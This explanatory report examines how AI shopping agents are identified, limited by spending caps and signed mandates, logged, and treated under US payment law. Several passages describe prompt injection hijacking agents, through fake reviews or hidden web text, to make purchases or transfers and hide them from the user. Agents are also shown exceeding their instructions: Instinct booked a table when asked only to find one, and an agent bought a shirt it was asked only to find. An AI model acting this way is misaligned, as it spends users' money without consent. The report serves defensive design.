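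Chan and colleagues add two kinds of information that an ID could carry. Identity binding links the agent to a legal person, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. The person's name need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only when the law allows. Certification consists of claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data after a task.

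A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the company did too little to turn them away. An approval scheme for shopping agents could fail in the same way.

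### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, the most developed identification system in use, is meant to be more reliable than the user-agent string, which anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major works at Google.

An agent provider creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent's software signs its requests to websites with the private key. A website that receives a request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made a valid signature.

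A valid signature proves that the request came from someone holding a key published at that address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also may not cover the content of an order, because the draft lets an agent sign only the website's name. Anyone who captured such a request could reuse its signature on that website for a different order until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Agents can also sign the content, and should do so for purchases.

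A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, because most web traffic is unsigned. A shop that blocked every unsigned visitor to keep out disguised agents would also turn away its human customers.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the subject. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating the users themselves. The group planned to submit its main standards for approval in April 2026, but the protocol was still a draft in August.

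### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

The Web Bot Auth standard is not yet final. Visa and Mastercard already use it to identify agents, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post on Cloudflare's blog.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets an agent and then issues it a signing key. The merchant checks the agent's signature, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists what an approved agent sends: a signal that it intends to view or buy a specific product, data on whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and, if the merchant wants it, payment information.

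Visa tells developers that this lets the merchant verify the user's permission as well as the agent's identity. The listed data only partly support that claim. The signal about buying comes from the agent, so an agent that had misunderstood its user or been hijacked by an attacker could send the same signal.

Mastercard also registers and verifies agents before they can pay. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that each approved agent pays with "agentic tokens", which replace the card number and show that an agent made the payment. The agent can enter a code based on such a token in the card fields of an ordinary checkout page. A shop can avoid writing new software by having its content delivery network, the company that relays its web traffic, check the agent's signature. Paying this way is safer than having agents type customers' real card details into websites,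 a practice that six banks criticised in September.

Shops that integrate more closely with Mastercard's scheme can also receive the basket's contents, the spending limit and the duration of the user's permission. These details come much closer to showing what the agent is allowed to do.

Adoption is growing from a low base. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double in the coming months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). On 18 November, Visa began the second phase of its preparation programme in Asia-Pacific with more than 50 payment firms and merchants, whose tests will include how to recognise trusted agents (FinWave Japan, *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*, 2026). These figures count companies, not purchases or signed requests. *Visa targets more agentic commerce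 amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agents were still making few purchases in late October.

### Can the EU's identity wallet carry a delegation?

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores verified facts about a person, such as her name, age or qualifications, and lets her reveal only the ones a website needs. It could give a shop strong proof of who is behind an agent.

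It is less clear whether the wallet can show what its owner allowed the agent to do. The wallet lets people make legally recognised electronic signatures, so she could in principle sign a delegation record with it. The regulation also covers proof that one person may represent another, but an AI agent is not a person. The regulation sets no format for permissions given to software and does not require shops to accept them. The wallet also requires its owner to approve each disclosure, so she would have to sign the record beforehand for the agent to shop while she sleeps. Chan and colleagues list the use of national wallets for agents as an open research question.

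### One hotel booking, four signatures

Suppose a user asks her agent for a hotel room in Lisbon from 12 to 14 March, for at most €150 a night and with free cancellation. The agent reserves a room on a booking site for €140 a night, but she cannot cancel it. Four parties each check one signature, and all four signatures are valid.

| Who checks | Signature | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
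|---|---|---|---|
| The booking site's content delivery network | The agent provider's, on the web request | The request came from a holder of the provider's key | Which user sent the agent, and whether it may book |
| The booking site | The login provider's, on the user's ID token | The login provider vouches for this customer | Whether she asked for a booking |
| The card network | The one on the payment credential | The credential is genuine and belongs to this payment | Whether this is the room she wanted |
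| The hotel | The user's, on the delegation record | Someone with her key allowed this agent to book on these dates for up to €150 a night | Whether the record matches what she asked for |

Before anyone signed anything, the model translated her request into a rule and left out free cancellation. She approved the rule without noticing the omission. If the rule had required free cancellation, the hotel's software could have refused the booking.

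The signatures would also remain valid if a prompt injection in a fake review had steered the agent towards a bad hotel. But the attacker could only choose among hotels that cost €150 or less on those two nights. A password or an unrestricted card would have allowed far more damage.

The four credentials also have to refer to one another, or a thief could combine a genuine ID token from one booking with a genuine payment credential from another. In South and colleagues' design, the delegation token includes a digital fingerprint of the other two tokens. Mastercard's testing guide for merchants, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, includes a check that a one-time number ties the payment credential to the transaction.

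Many shops and hotels will not perform all four checks. Mastercard's guide sorts its tests into three levels. At the basic level, an agent must only be able to find products and check out. The middle level adds checks of the agent, the customer and the payment credential. The merchant tests whether a purchase stays within the user's limits only at the most advanced level. A hotel that stopped at the middle level would know whose agent it was dealing with, but not what the user had allowed it to do.

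### Anonymity and tracking

If websites can identify every agent, they can choose which ones to exclude. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that shops might block price-comparison bots and housing sites might block bots that look for discrimination. People would also find it harder to collect public information automatically without revealing who they are.

One proposal is for an independent organisation to vet bot operators and give each one it approves an anonymous credential. A bot could then prove mathematically that it holds such a credential without revealing which one. A website could limit how many requests each bot makes, but could not use the credential to single out a bot or link its visits.

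Because of this protection, a site could not use the credentials to ban a specific agent or audit its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an abusive operator can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap, and that some attacks become harder to detect. They also caution that their design has had little security analysis so far.

Anonymous credentials are more useful for browsing than for buying. To deliver shoes, a shop needs an address and payment no matter who orders them, so asking for identification at checkout takes away little privacy. Asking for it on every product page takes away much more, because the shop then learns what each person looked at but did not buy.

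Tracking across sites is harder to avoid. In South and colleagues' proposed scheme, the login provider helps verify the user's credentials and can see which services her agent visits. Over a year, this could reveal her doctor, her bank and her shopping habits. She could use a different pseudonym at each site, or hold her credentials herself and show shops only the necessary parts, as the EU wallet allows. Both options make the system more complex.

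Luitel's proposal has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Every company involved in a purchase would record the same random reference number so that investigators could later match their records. Even a random number can link a person's activities, so Luitel would make it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could also use leaked logs of an agent's activity to find valuable targets and learn which websites to plant instructions on.

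### Small and self-hosted agents

Approval schemes favour companies, because a firm with a legal department can apply to Visa and Mastercard for approval, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home is unlikely to go through vetting to buy shoes.

Web Bot Auth is more open, because anyone who controls a suitable web address can publish a key there without asking permission. But a shop may ignore keys it does not know. South and colleagues consider their scheme feasible for self-hosted agents, although they mainly describe organisations that already manage their staff's digital identities. The vetting bodies that Rescorla and Barnes envisage might admit registered companies, or anyone who pays $100. Such a fee would deter some abuse, but it would be expensive for a hobbyist who wants to buy one pair of shoes.

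If shops accepted only approved agents, some people who host their own agents would switch to a large provider. Others would let their agents pose as human customers, as they might under a blanket ban, and so escape the technical controls.

Signing requests is harder when the agent runs in the user's own browser. If the provider put its private key in the software, any user could copy the key and sign requests from other programs. If it kept the key on its own servers, the browser would have to contact them for signatures, which would slow the agent down and let the provider see more of what the user does.

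### Keys that belong to companies

The draft standard for Web Bot Auth forbids tying a signing key to a specific person, so that websites cannot use keys to track people. The key represents a company, a role or a product. A provider with a million users may therefore sign all their agents' requests with the same key.

This protects users' privacy but makes misuse harder to deal with. If one user's agent places fifty false hotel bookings, the hotel sees only the provider's key. It can either block the provider, including all its innocent users, or let the agent return. Someone who hosts her own agent and uses her own key lacks this privacy, because a key used by only one person identifies her in practice, even if the standard forbids it.

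A provider could give each agent a temporary ID and keep a private list that links the IDs to its users. The hotel could then report an agent's ID, and the provider could suspend that agent without revealing its user's name. This works only if the provider cooperates, and a person who wants compensation may still need the name.

Linking an agent to a named person does not establish who owes the hotel money. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. For example, the user may have signed a valid delegation record for an agent that the provider designed badly.

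## Spending limits, signed mandates and logs

An agent can still buy the wrong shoes even when the shop knows whom it acts for. Spending limits cap the cost of the mistake, and a signed record of those limits lets the shop check an order against them before accepting it. Logs are useful later if the user and the companies disagree about what she asked for.

### How much a capped agent can spend

A user can limit her agent's spending per purchase or per period, and by shop or type of goods. She can also set an expiry date for the permission, cancel it, or make the agent ask before it spends more than a certain amount.

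A cap on each purchase is the easiest limit to understand, but it gives the user little protection on its own. An agent that may spend $50 at a time and makes 20 purchases a day can spend up to $1,000 a day until the user notices. A cap on total spending limits the loss no matter how many purchases the agent makes or how long the user takes to notice.

The table shows the most that a hijacked agent making 20 purchases a day could spend.

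| Limits | In one day | In ten days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 per purchase, $100 per day | $100 | $1,000 |
| $50 per purchase, $100 per day, $300 in total | $100 | $300 |
| The same, with permission ending after one day | $100 | $100 |

Approval thresholds have a similar gap. If the agent must ask before any purchase above $50, a hijacked agent can place twenty orders of $49 and spend $980 without asking. To prevent this, the wallet or bank has to apply the threshold to the agent's total spending since the last approval. Separate caps also add up, so a limit of $100 a day at each of ten shops allows $1,000 a day.

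How well a limit on types of goods works depends on who enforces it. Card networks classify shops rather than products, so a card that works only in supermarkets will still pay for gift cards, which a thief can easily resell. The shop knows what is in the basket, but it can enforce the limit only if someone tells it the limit.

A spending cap can't ensure that a purchase is worth the money. A €120 limit would allow a €115 order for running shoes from a fake shop that never sends them. A cap also applies only to one way of paying, so it won't restrict what an agent spends by logging in to a shop where the user has saved another card.

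An agent can also commit its user to later costs. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A spending limit might not have stopped this, since restaurants often charge nothing until a guest cancels. Yeh would have needed to restrict bookings as well as payments.

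### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further. The first version of AP2 supported purchases with the user present, and the current version, 0.2, also covers purchases made while the user is away.

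AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two kinds. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the shop's payment processor and to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other firm that holds the user's card details. It may also go to the card network. Because of this split, the card network doesn't need to see what the user bought.

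Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed one approves a specific basket at a specific price.

| Mandate | What it can contain | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The user, or the agent provider on her behalf |
| Open payment | Price range, total budget, frequency, dates, and permitted shops and cards | The user, or the agent provider on her behalf |
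| Closed checkout | The shop's signed description of the basket | The same signer if the user is present; the agent if she is away |
| Closed payment | The amount, the shop, the card and a digital fingerprint of the basket | The same signer if the user is present; the agent if she is away |

When the user is present, she needs only the closed mandates. The agent fills a basket and the shop signs a description of it. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her the basket and the payment, and she approves both, for example with a fingerprint. This surface must be ordinary software with no language model, so that a hijacked model cannot change what she sees.

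### Buying while the user is away

Suppose the shoe buyer wants a particular pair if the price falls below €100 within a month. Under AP2, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates with the product's ID, a quantity of one, a maximum price, a shop and an expiry date.
2. The trusted surface shows her these limits. She approves them, and its software signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
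3. Two weeks later the price falls to €95. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it.
4. The agent's software creates the closed mandates and signs them with the agent's own key.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the product and quantity against the open checkout mandate. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket, and the sale goes through.
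7. The shop and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

If a shop cannot check one of the limits, it must reject the mandate, and can then ask the user to approve the final basket herself. It can also require her approval if her request does not name an exact product.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent that tried to buy boots for €300 would fail at the fifth step because of the price, and at the sixth because of the product. A hijacked agent could still make a poor purchase within the limits.

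AP2 offers weaker protection against repeat orders. Its rules forbid an agent from using the same open mandate for a second basket unless the shop or payment firm rejected the first, but this depends on the agent provider's software. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. If the agent provider's software failed and none of the others checked, the agent could buy several pairs at €95 each. AP2 also has a total budget limit, and whoever checks it must add up earlier payments, but that limit is meant for deliberate repeat purchases.

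Cancelling a signed mandate is also hard, because it still looks valid to a shop that has not heard that the user changed her mind. AP2 recommends the shortest workable expiry time, and its sample mandates last an hour. An hour would be too short for someone waiting a month for a price to fall.

### What an AP2 mandate can miss

The shoe buyer originally asked for running shoes under €120 by Friday. AP2 can enforce the price, but its product limit uses lists of product IDs. The agent would have to find suitable shoes before she signed, or she would have to leave out the product limit and rely on the price and the choice of shops.

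AP2's built-in limits do not cover a category of goods, a delivery date or a right to cancel. The user who wanted a Lisbon hotel with free cancellation could not have required the free cancellation with these limits alone. Developers can define new limits, but a shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as not met. This is the safe choice, but unusual limits will often stop a purchase until the user returns.

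The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, and its sample mandates use cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent's software wrote a $100 limit as 10,000 cents and the payment firm read the number as dollars, the limit would become $10,000.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on who signed it. In one version of AP2, the user signs with her own credential, issued by an organisation that the shop trusts. In the other, the agent provider signs and vouches that she agreed. The second is simpler because she doesn't need a credential beforehand. But if she later disputes the purchase with the provider, its signature proves only that the provider's system recorded an approval.

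Shops must support mandates for them to work. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of shopping standards that can include AP2, activates mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. Card payments still lack a common way to share what the user allowed. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing one.

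Mastercard has contributed a related standard called Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says it and AP2 complement each other: AP2 standardises how users give and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how companies verify that consent as evidence.

### A payment token that restricts the shop

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a simpler control, which gives the shop a restricted payment token instead of the user's card number. The protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to one use at one shop in one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time.

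These limits protect the user if the shop tries to charge too much or a thief steals the token. They protect much less against the agent's own mistakes, because the agent sets the limits. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the maximum to the transaction's total. If the agent puts ten pairs of shoes in the basket by mistake, the token will cover all ten.

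Unlike an open AP2 mandate, the token can't stop an agent from buying boots when its user approved a specific pair of running shoes, because the token's limits don't include a list of permitted products or the user's signature. The user has to catch the error herself when the agent asks her to confirm the order, as ChatGPT Wallet does. The agent can also cancel the token at any time, but this helps only if someone notices the mistake before the shop charges her.

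### Three accurate records of one shirt

In Luitel's example from August 2026, a user asks her agent only to find a shirt, but the agent buys it. If she disputes the charge, three companies can each produce an accurate record, but the records may not settle the dispute.

| Record | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's | An order came through her account, with valid access | That she allowed this purchase |
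| The agent provider's | She told the agent not to buy a shirt | That this charge came from that task |
| The payment service's | Someone charged her for the shirt | What she told the agent |

The shop and the payment service may also use different identifiers for the customer. An investigator could match the records by time and amount. But if the customer had also asked her agent to buy a birthday present that day, the shop could argue that the shirt was the present.

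Luitel sets five conditions for a chain of evidence that would resolve this:

1. A signed record links the user's account, the agent at a specific time, and the task.
2. That record includes limits for this task, such as a ban on buying or on letting another agent buy.
3. Something verifiable, such as a shared reference number, links the companies' records to the task.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action.
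5. Companies keep their records in a form that reveals later changes.

The check before each action would have stopped the purchase. The other conditions make that check reliable and help to settle disputes if it fails. Luitel would also give the user a plain receipt showing that the agent searched three shops and tried to buy, but the shop blocked the purchase because she had not authorised it.

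AP2 meets some of these conditions. A shop that required a signed mandate would have refused the order, because the user had not signed one. But a shop that also accepted orders through her ordinary account would still have sold the shirt.

AP2 also doesn't cover how an agent works out what its user wants. Luitel wants the provider to keep the user's original request alongside the limits the user approved, so that an investigator could spot where the two differ. Without the request, if the user had asked for free cancellation and the mandate omitted it, the mandate would look like proof that the user never asked.

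### What to log, and how to reveal changes

A useful log for a personal agent would contain the user's request, the limits they approved, every action the agent took, and the results. It should also record the web pages and messages the agent read, because otherwise a prompt injection may leave no trace. The software version, model version and time of each action would help investigators reconstruct what happened.

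The log should not contain card numbers or passwords. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* warns developers that card details in a tool's normal output may be captured in the model's transcript and the system's logs. It tells developers of hosted agents to save the details in a separate file.

A company that keeps a log could change it before handing it over. One common way to reveal this uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short digital fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text produces a different fingerprint. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record from that record and the previous fingerprint:

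- *h₁* = H(user asks for a shirt and says not to buy it)
- *h₂* = H(*h₁*, agent searches three shops)
- *h₃* = H(*h₂*, agent places an order)

If someone at the company later deletes "not to buy it" from the first record, *h₁* changes, and so do *h₂* and *h₃*. The company could recalculate all three, so somebody else needs a copy of *h₃*. The agent provider could send it to the user's phone with her receipt. If the log the provider later produces gives a different *h₃*, she knows that someone has changed the log.

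This method shows whether a log has changed since the provider sent out the fingerprint, but not whether the provider originally entered something false or left out an action. Signed records from other companies help detect such problems. For example, the agent receives AP2 receipts from both the shop and the payment processor, and each contains a fingerprint of the mandate.

An outside copy of the log is even more important for self-hosted agents, because a hijacked agent that can delete files may also be able to delete a log stored on the same laptop.

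### Who keeps the records, and for how long

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists who may be able to supply evidence in a dispute. The agent or the shop may have the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, credential provider, card network or payment processor may have the payment mandate and its receipt. But AP2 sets no retention period for these records and no procedure for retrieving them. If an agent provider closes a user's account, she might have to ask the shop for the evidence she needs against the provider.

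Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists 59 agent incidents since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. If the companies involved had deleted their logs after 60 days, the evidence in at least half of the cases would have been gone before the incident was discovered.

Keeping full logs for years would create privacy risks, since a personal agent's log can include private messages, purchases and browsing. A provider could delete browsing details sooner than mandates and receipts. That would preserve evidence of what the user allowed, but investigators might lose the record of a web page that misled the agent.

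Short or incomplete logs are a problem in companies as well. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, had senior executives work through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company whose audit trails were too incomplete to reconstruct what an agent had done.

### What digital wallets do by default

Consumer wallets currently rely more on user approval than on signed limits. Stripe's Link, a digital wallet with more than 300 million users, lets people connect an agent. By default, the agent gets a single-use payment credential, and the user must approve the amount of every purchase with her face, fingerprint or a passkey (a login key stored on her device).

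Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount, and are responsible for every purchase even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The agent also writes the description that the user reads before approving. It could describe running shoes, receive approval for €115 and then order sandals at that price. With AP2, by contrast, a user who is present approves the shop's own signed description of the basket.

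Link does limit the damage in other ways:

- The user has 30 minutes to approve a request, after which it expires.
- If the final price is higher than the amount she approved, the agent must ask again.
- Link sets a spending limit that depends on her purchase behaviour and the agent. It resets daily, and she cannot raise it.
- If she disconnects the agent, its unused cards and open requests expire.
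- The app keeps a log of what the agent did.

Stripe's developer documentation also describes limits per purchase and per thirty days, although any of these may be unlimited for a given user. With only a daily limit, losses would grow for as long as the user kept approving bad purchases.

It is less clear whether people can let an agent spend without approving each purchase. Stripe wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that it planned to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* now advertises that users can "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But Link's support page still describes approval of every purchase as a security requirement.

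Other companies use the same wallet. Stripe announced that Meta's agent, Muse, lets US users pay through Link and asks them to approve each total in the chat. Approval in the chat is safe only if ordinary software, not the model, displays the request and records the answer. Link also supports payments for Grok Bot and for Instinct, the assistant that booked Yeh's table.

A wallet provider can impose these controls on agents it doesn't supply. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill*, an add-on for an agent called Hermes, explains that Hermes cannot approve its own spending and must wait for the user to respond in Link. Requiring approval outside the agent would also protect someone who hosts her own, as long as she gave it no other way to pay.

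When something goes wrong, Link sends users to different companies depending on the problem. Link handles charges above the approved amount, the shop handles missing or damaged goods, and the agent's platform handles a wrong choice of product. If the shoe buyer receives sandals, she first has to find out whether the agent ordered them or the shop packed the wrong box. Link's log may help, but the agent's platform may hold the only record of what she asked for.

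## Whether a purchase the user did not want counts as authorised

Payment law in the US, the EU and the UK distinguishes unauthorised payments from mistaken ones. A cardholder usually gets back nearly all of the money a thief spends on her stolen card, but her bank owes her nothing if she buys boots and regrets it. An unwanted purchase by an AI agent can resemble either case, because the user allowed the agent to make payments but did not agree to that purchase.

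If the payment counts as authorised, the user bears the loss unless she can return the goods or recover the money from the agent provider. If it counts as unauthorised, her bank must refund most or all of it and may pass the cost on to the shop. Whether the sales contract binds her is a separate question.

### Debit cards and bank transfers in the US

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation E. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if:

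- a person other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit from it

An agent with a $120 limit has no actual authority to spend $300, so the definition seems to favour its user.

An exception removes most of that protection. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her "access device", unless she had already told her bank that the person could no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of making transfers from her account, which includes an online banking password.

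The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exception when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, which leaves the consumer "fully liable". If the shoe buyer lends a friend her debit card to buy $120 shoes and he buys $300 boots, she is liable for the whole $300. But the same comment treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from her through fraud or robbery.

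### Two business days and sixty days

The user's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The limits below come from the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has her card or code | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

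In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner notices the same day but tells her bank only on Friday. If the thief took $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she is liable for $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, or $500 in total. If he took $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she is liable for only $150, because her liability for everything he took in the first two business days is limited to $50.

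The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, whether or not the customer reads it. This is a risk for someone who relies on an agent to read her statements, because a thief who hijacked the agent could make it hide his transfers from her.

Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if a customer writes her PIN on her debit card. A bank also cannot use its terms to make customers pay more for an unauthorised transfer. Banks have begun to warn customers about agents. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 24 November that the bank was holding customers responsible for how their agents behave with their money. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) described similar warnings from major US banks. These warnings may be accurate for transfers that count as authorised, but they cannot remove the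 limits for unauthorised ones.

The bank also has to prove that a transfer was authorised. If it needs more than ten business days to investigate, it can generally take up to 45 days in total, but it must credit the customer's account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 of that credit, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

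### Is an agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation. Software is neither, so a court would have to decide who initiated the agent's transfer.

The agent could count as the user's instrument, in which case she initiated the transfer herself and it cannot be unauthorised. A bank would probably cite the Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's assistant was only its user's tool, although that case concerned hacking law, not payments.

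Alternatively, the court could treat the agent provider as the person who initiated the transfer, since an organisation can count as a person. The exception for access devices would then apply because the user gave the provider her card details or password. She would be fully liable until she told her bank to stop accepting the provider's transfers.

She therefore bears the cost of the agent's own mistake either way. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than her initiated it. She might argue that the exception does not apply because she gave her password to software and not to a person. But if the software is not a person and the provider did not initiate the transfer, no other person did.

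She could also say that the bank made an "incorrect" transfer, which is one of the errors listed in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. But the bank followed its instructions on both the amount and the shop, and the list does not include purchases of goods the customer did not want.

The choice between these readings matters more when a thief hijacks the agent. Suppose he hides text on a web page that makes the agent transfer money to him. The thief is a person, he had no authority, and the user never gave him her password. If he initiated the transfer, her loss is capped. But the bank could argue that the cap does not apply because the agent provider initiated the transfer, using a password she had supplied.

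The comment about fraud does not clearly resolve this. It covers someone who obtained the access device, but this thief never had her password and only got the agent to use it.

The user still has the better argument. The exception covers people she chose to trust with her account, and she did not choose the thief. Carelessness does not raise her liability under Regulation E, though the bank might call it careless to give an agent her password when nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. Her case is even stronger if she runs the agent on her own laptop, because there may then be no company to which she gave the password.

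A bank may struggle to tell whether an agent was hijacked or made a mistake. If hidden text hijacked the agent, a log that recorded the text would help the user rebut a claim that the agent had made a mistake. In November 2026 a panel at a banking conference discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

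### Credit cards in the US

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether that person had authority. As under Regulation E, a cardholder who gives someone her card is liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has already told the issuer to stop accepting that person's charges.

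Apparent authority makes it harder for the user to rely on a limit the shop could not see. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot buy fuel with its card, but not for charter flights, and he did so anyway. The Second Circuit held the company liable because nothing had alerted the fuel sellers to the restriction. A shop that receives an agent's order is in much the same position.

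Paying the bill can also create apparent authority. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, an employee used her employer's American Express card without actual or implied authority. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the employer had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying her charges after receiving the statements. A user who pays several months of bills for an agent's unwanted purchases might likewise have a weaker claim to a refund for later ones.

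Regulation Z is more favourable to the user than Regulation E in two respects, though. First, its comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. This fits prompt injection better, because the thief need not have obtained the card. Second, if someone without authority buys online with only the card number and the details printed on the card, the issuer may not charge the cardholder even the $50.

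### Disputing a credit card bill

A credit card customer can also dispute some purchases that she did authorise. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines a billing error to include a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This includes goods delivered late, to the wrong place or in the wrong quantity.

When an agent makes a mistake, the words "as agreed" matter because they refer to the agreement with the shop. If the agent ordered one pair of shoes and the shop sent ten, the user can dispute the charge. If the agent ordered ten by mistake and the shop sent ten, the shop delivered as agreed.

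She might refuse the parcel and argue that she never accepted the goods. The regulation's wording could support this argument, but its example is a customer who refuses goods because they "did not comply with the contract". A court that followed the example would reject her claim, since the shop sent what the agent ordered.

To use this right, she must send the card issuer a written notice that arrives within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She does not have to contact the shop first. The issuer then has two complete billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Until it does, she may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report her as late for doing so.

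A separate rule lets her raise most of her claims against the shop with the card issuer. She must first try to settle the dispute with the shop. In most cases the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The rule doesn't help her if the agent made a mistake and the shop did nothing wrong.

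### Card-network rules

The networks that connect banks and shops have their own rules, which in some ways protect customers more than federal law does. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, explains that the major networks have zero-liability policies for unauthorised transactions, so a customer often doesn't pay even the first $50. But those policies only help if the purchase was unauthorised, which is the point in dispute.

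The card networks' chargeback rules may be more useful. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes a payment back from the shop's bank. Chargebacks can cover missing or counterfeit goods and cancelled transactions, for debit cards as well as credit cards. If an agent pays a fake shop by debit card and nothing arrives, a chargeback may recover the money even though Regulation E does not clearly entitle the user to it. A chargeback would not normally help if an honest shop delivered what the agent ordered.

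A chargeback for an unauthorised online purchase usually moves the loss to the shop, unless the customer's bank confirmed her identity through a card network's security check. A shop could therefore bear the loss from a purchase by a hijacked agent, even though it had no way to tell that the agent had been hijacked.

The changes networks have made for agents mainly improve the evidence. For example, the spending limits that Mastercard's scheme can share could show that an agent with a $120 limit had spent $300, but the bank would still need a rule on who pays. American Express's promise to protect cardholders goes further because it concerns who pays.

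Payments outside the card networks may offer less protection. Participants at the association's symposium in late 2025 pointed to new payment systems for agents, such as x402, which may lack refund rights. The association considers it unclear how Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. An agent looking for the lowest price might choose such a system because it charges shops less, and the user might not learn about the weaker protection until she tries to get a refund.

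### Consent in the EU

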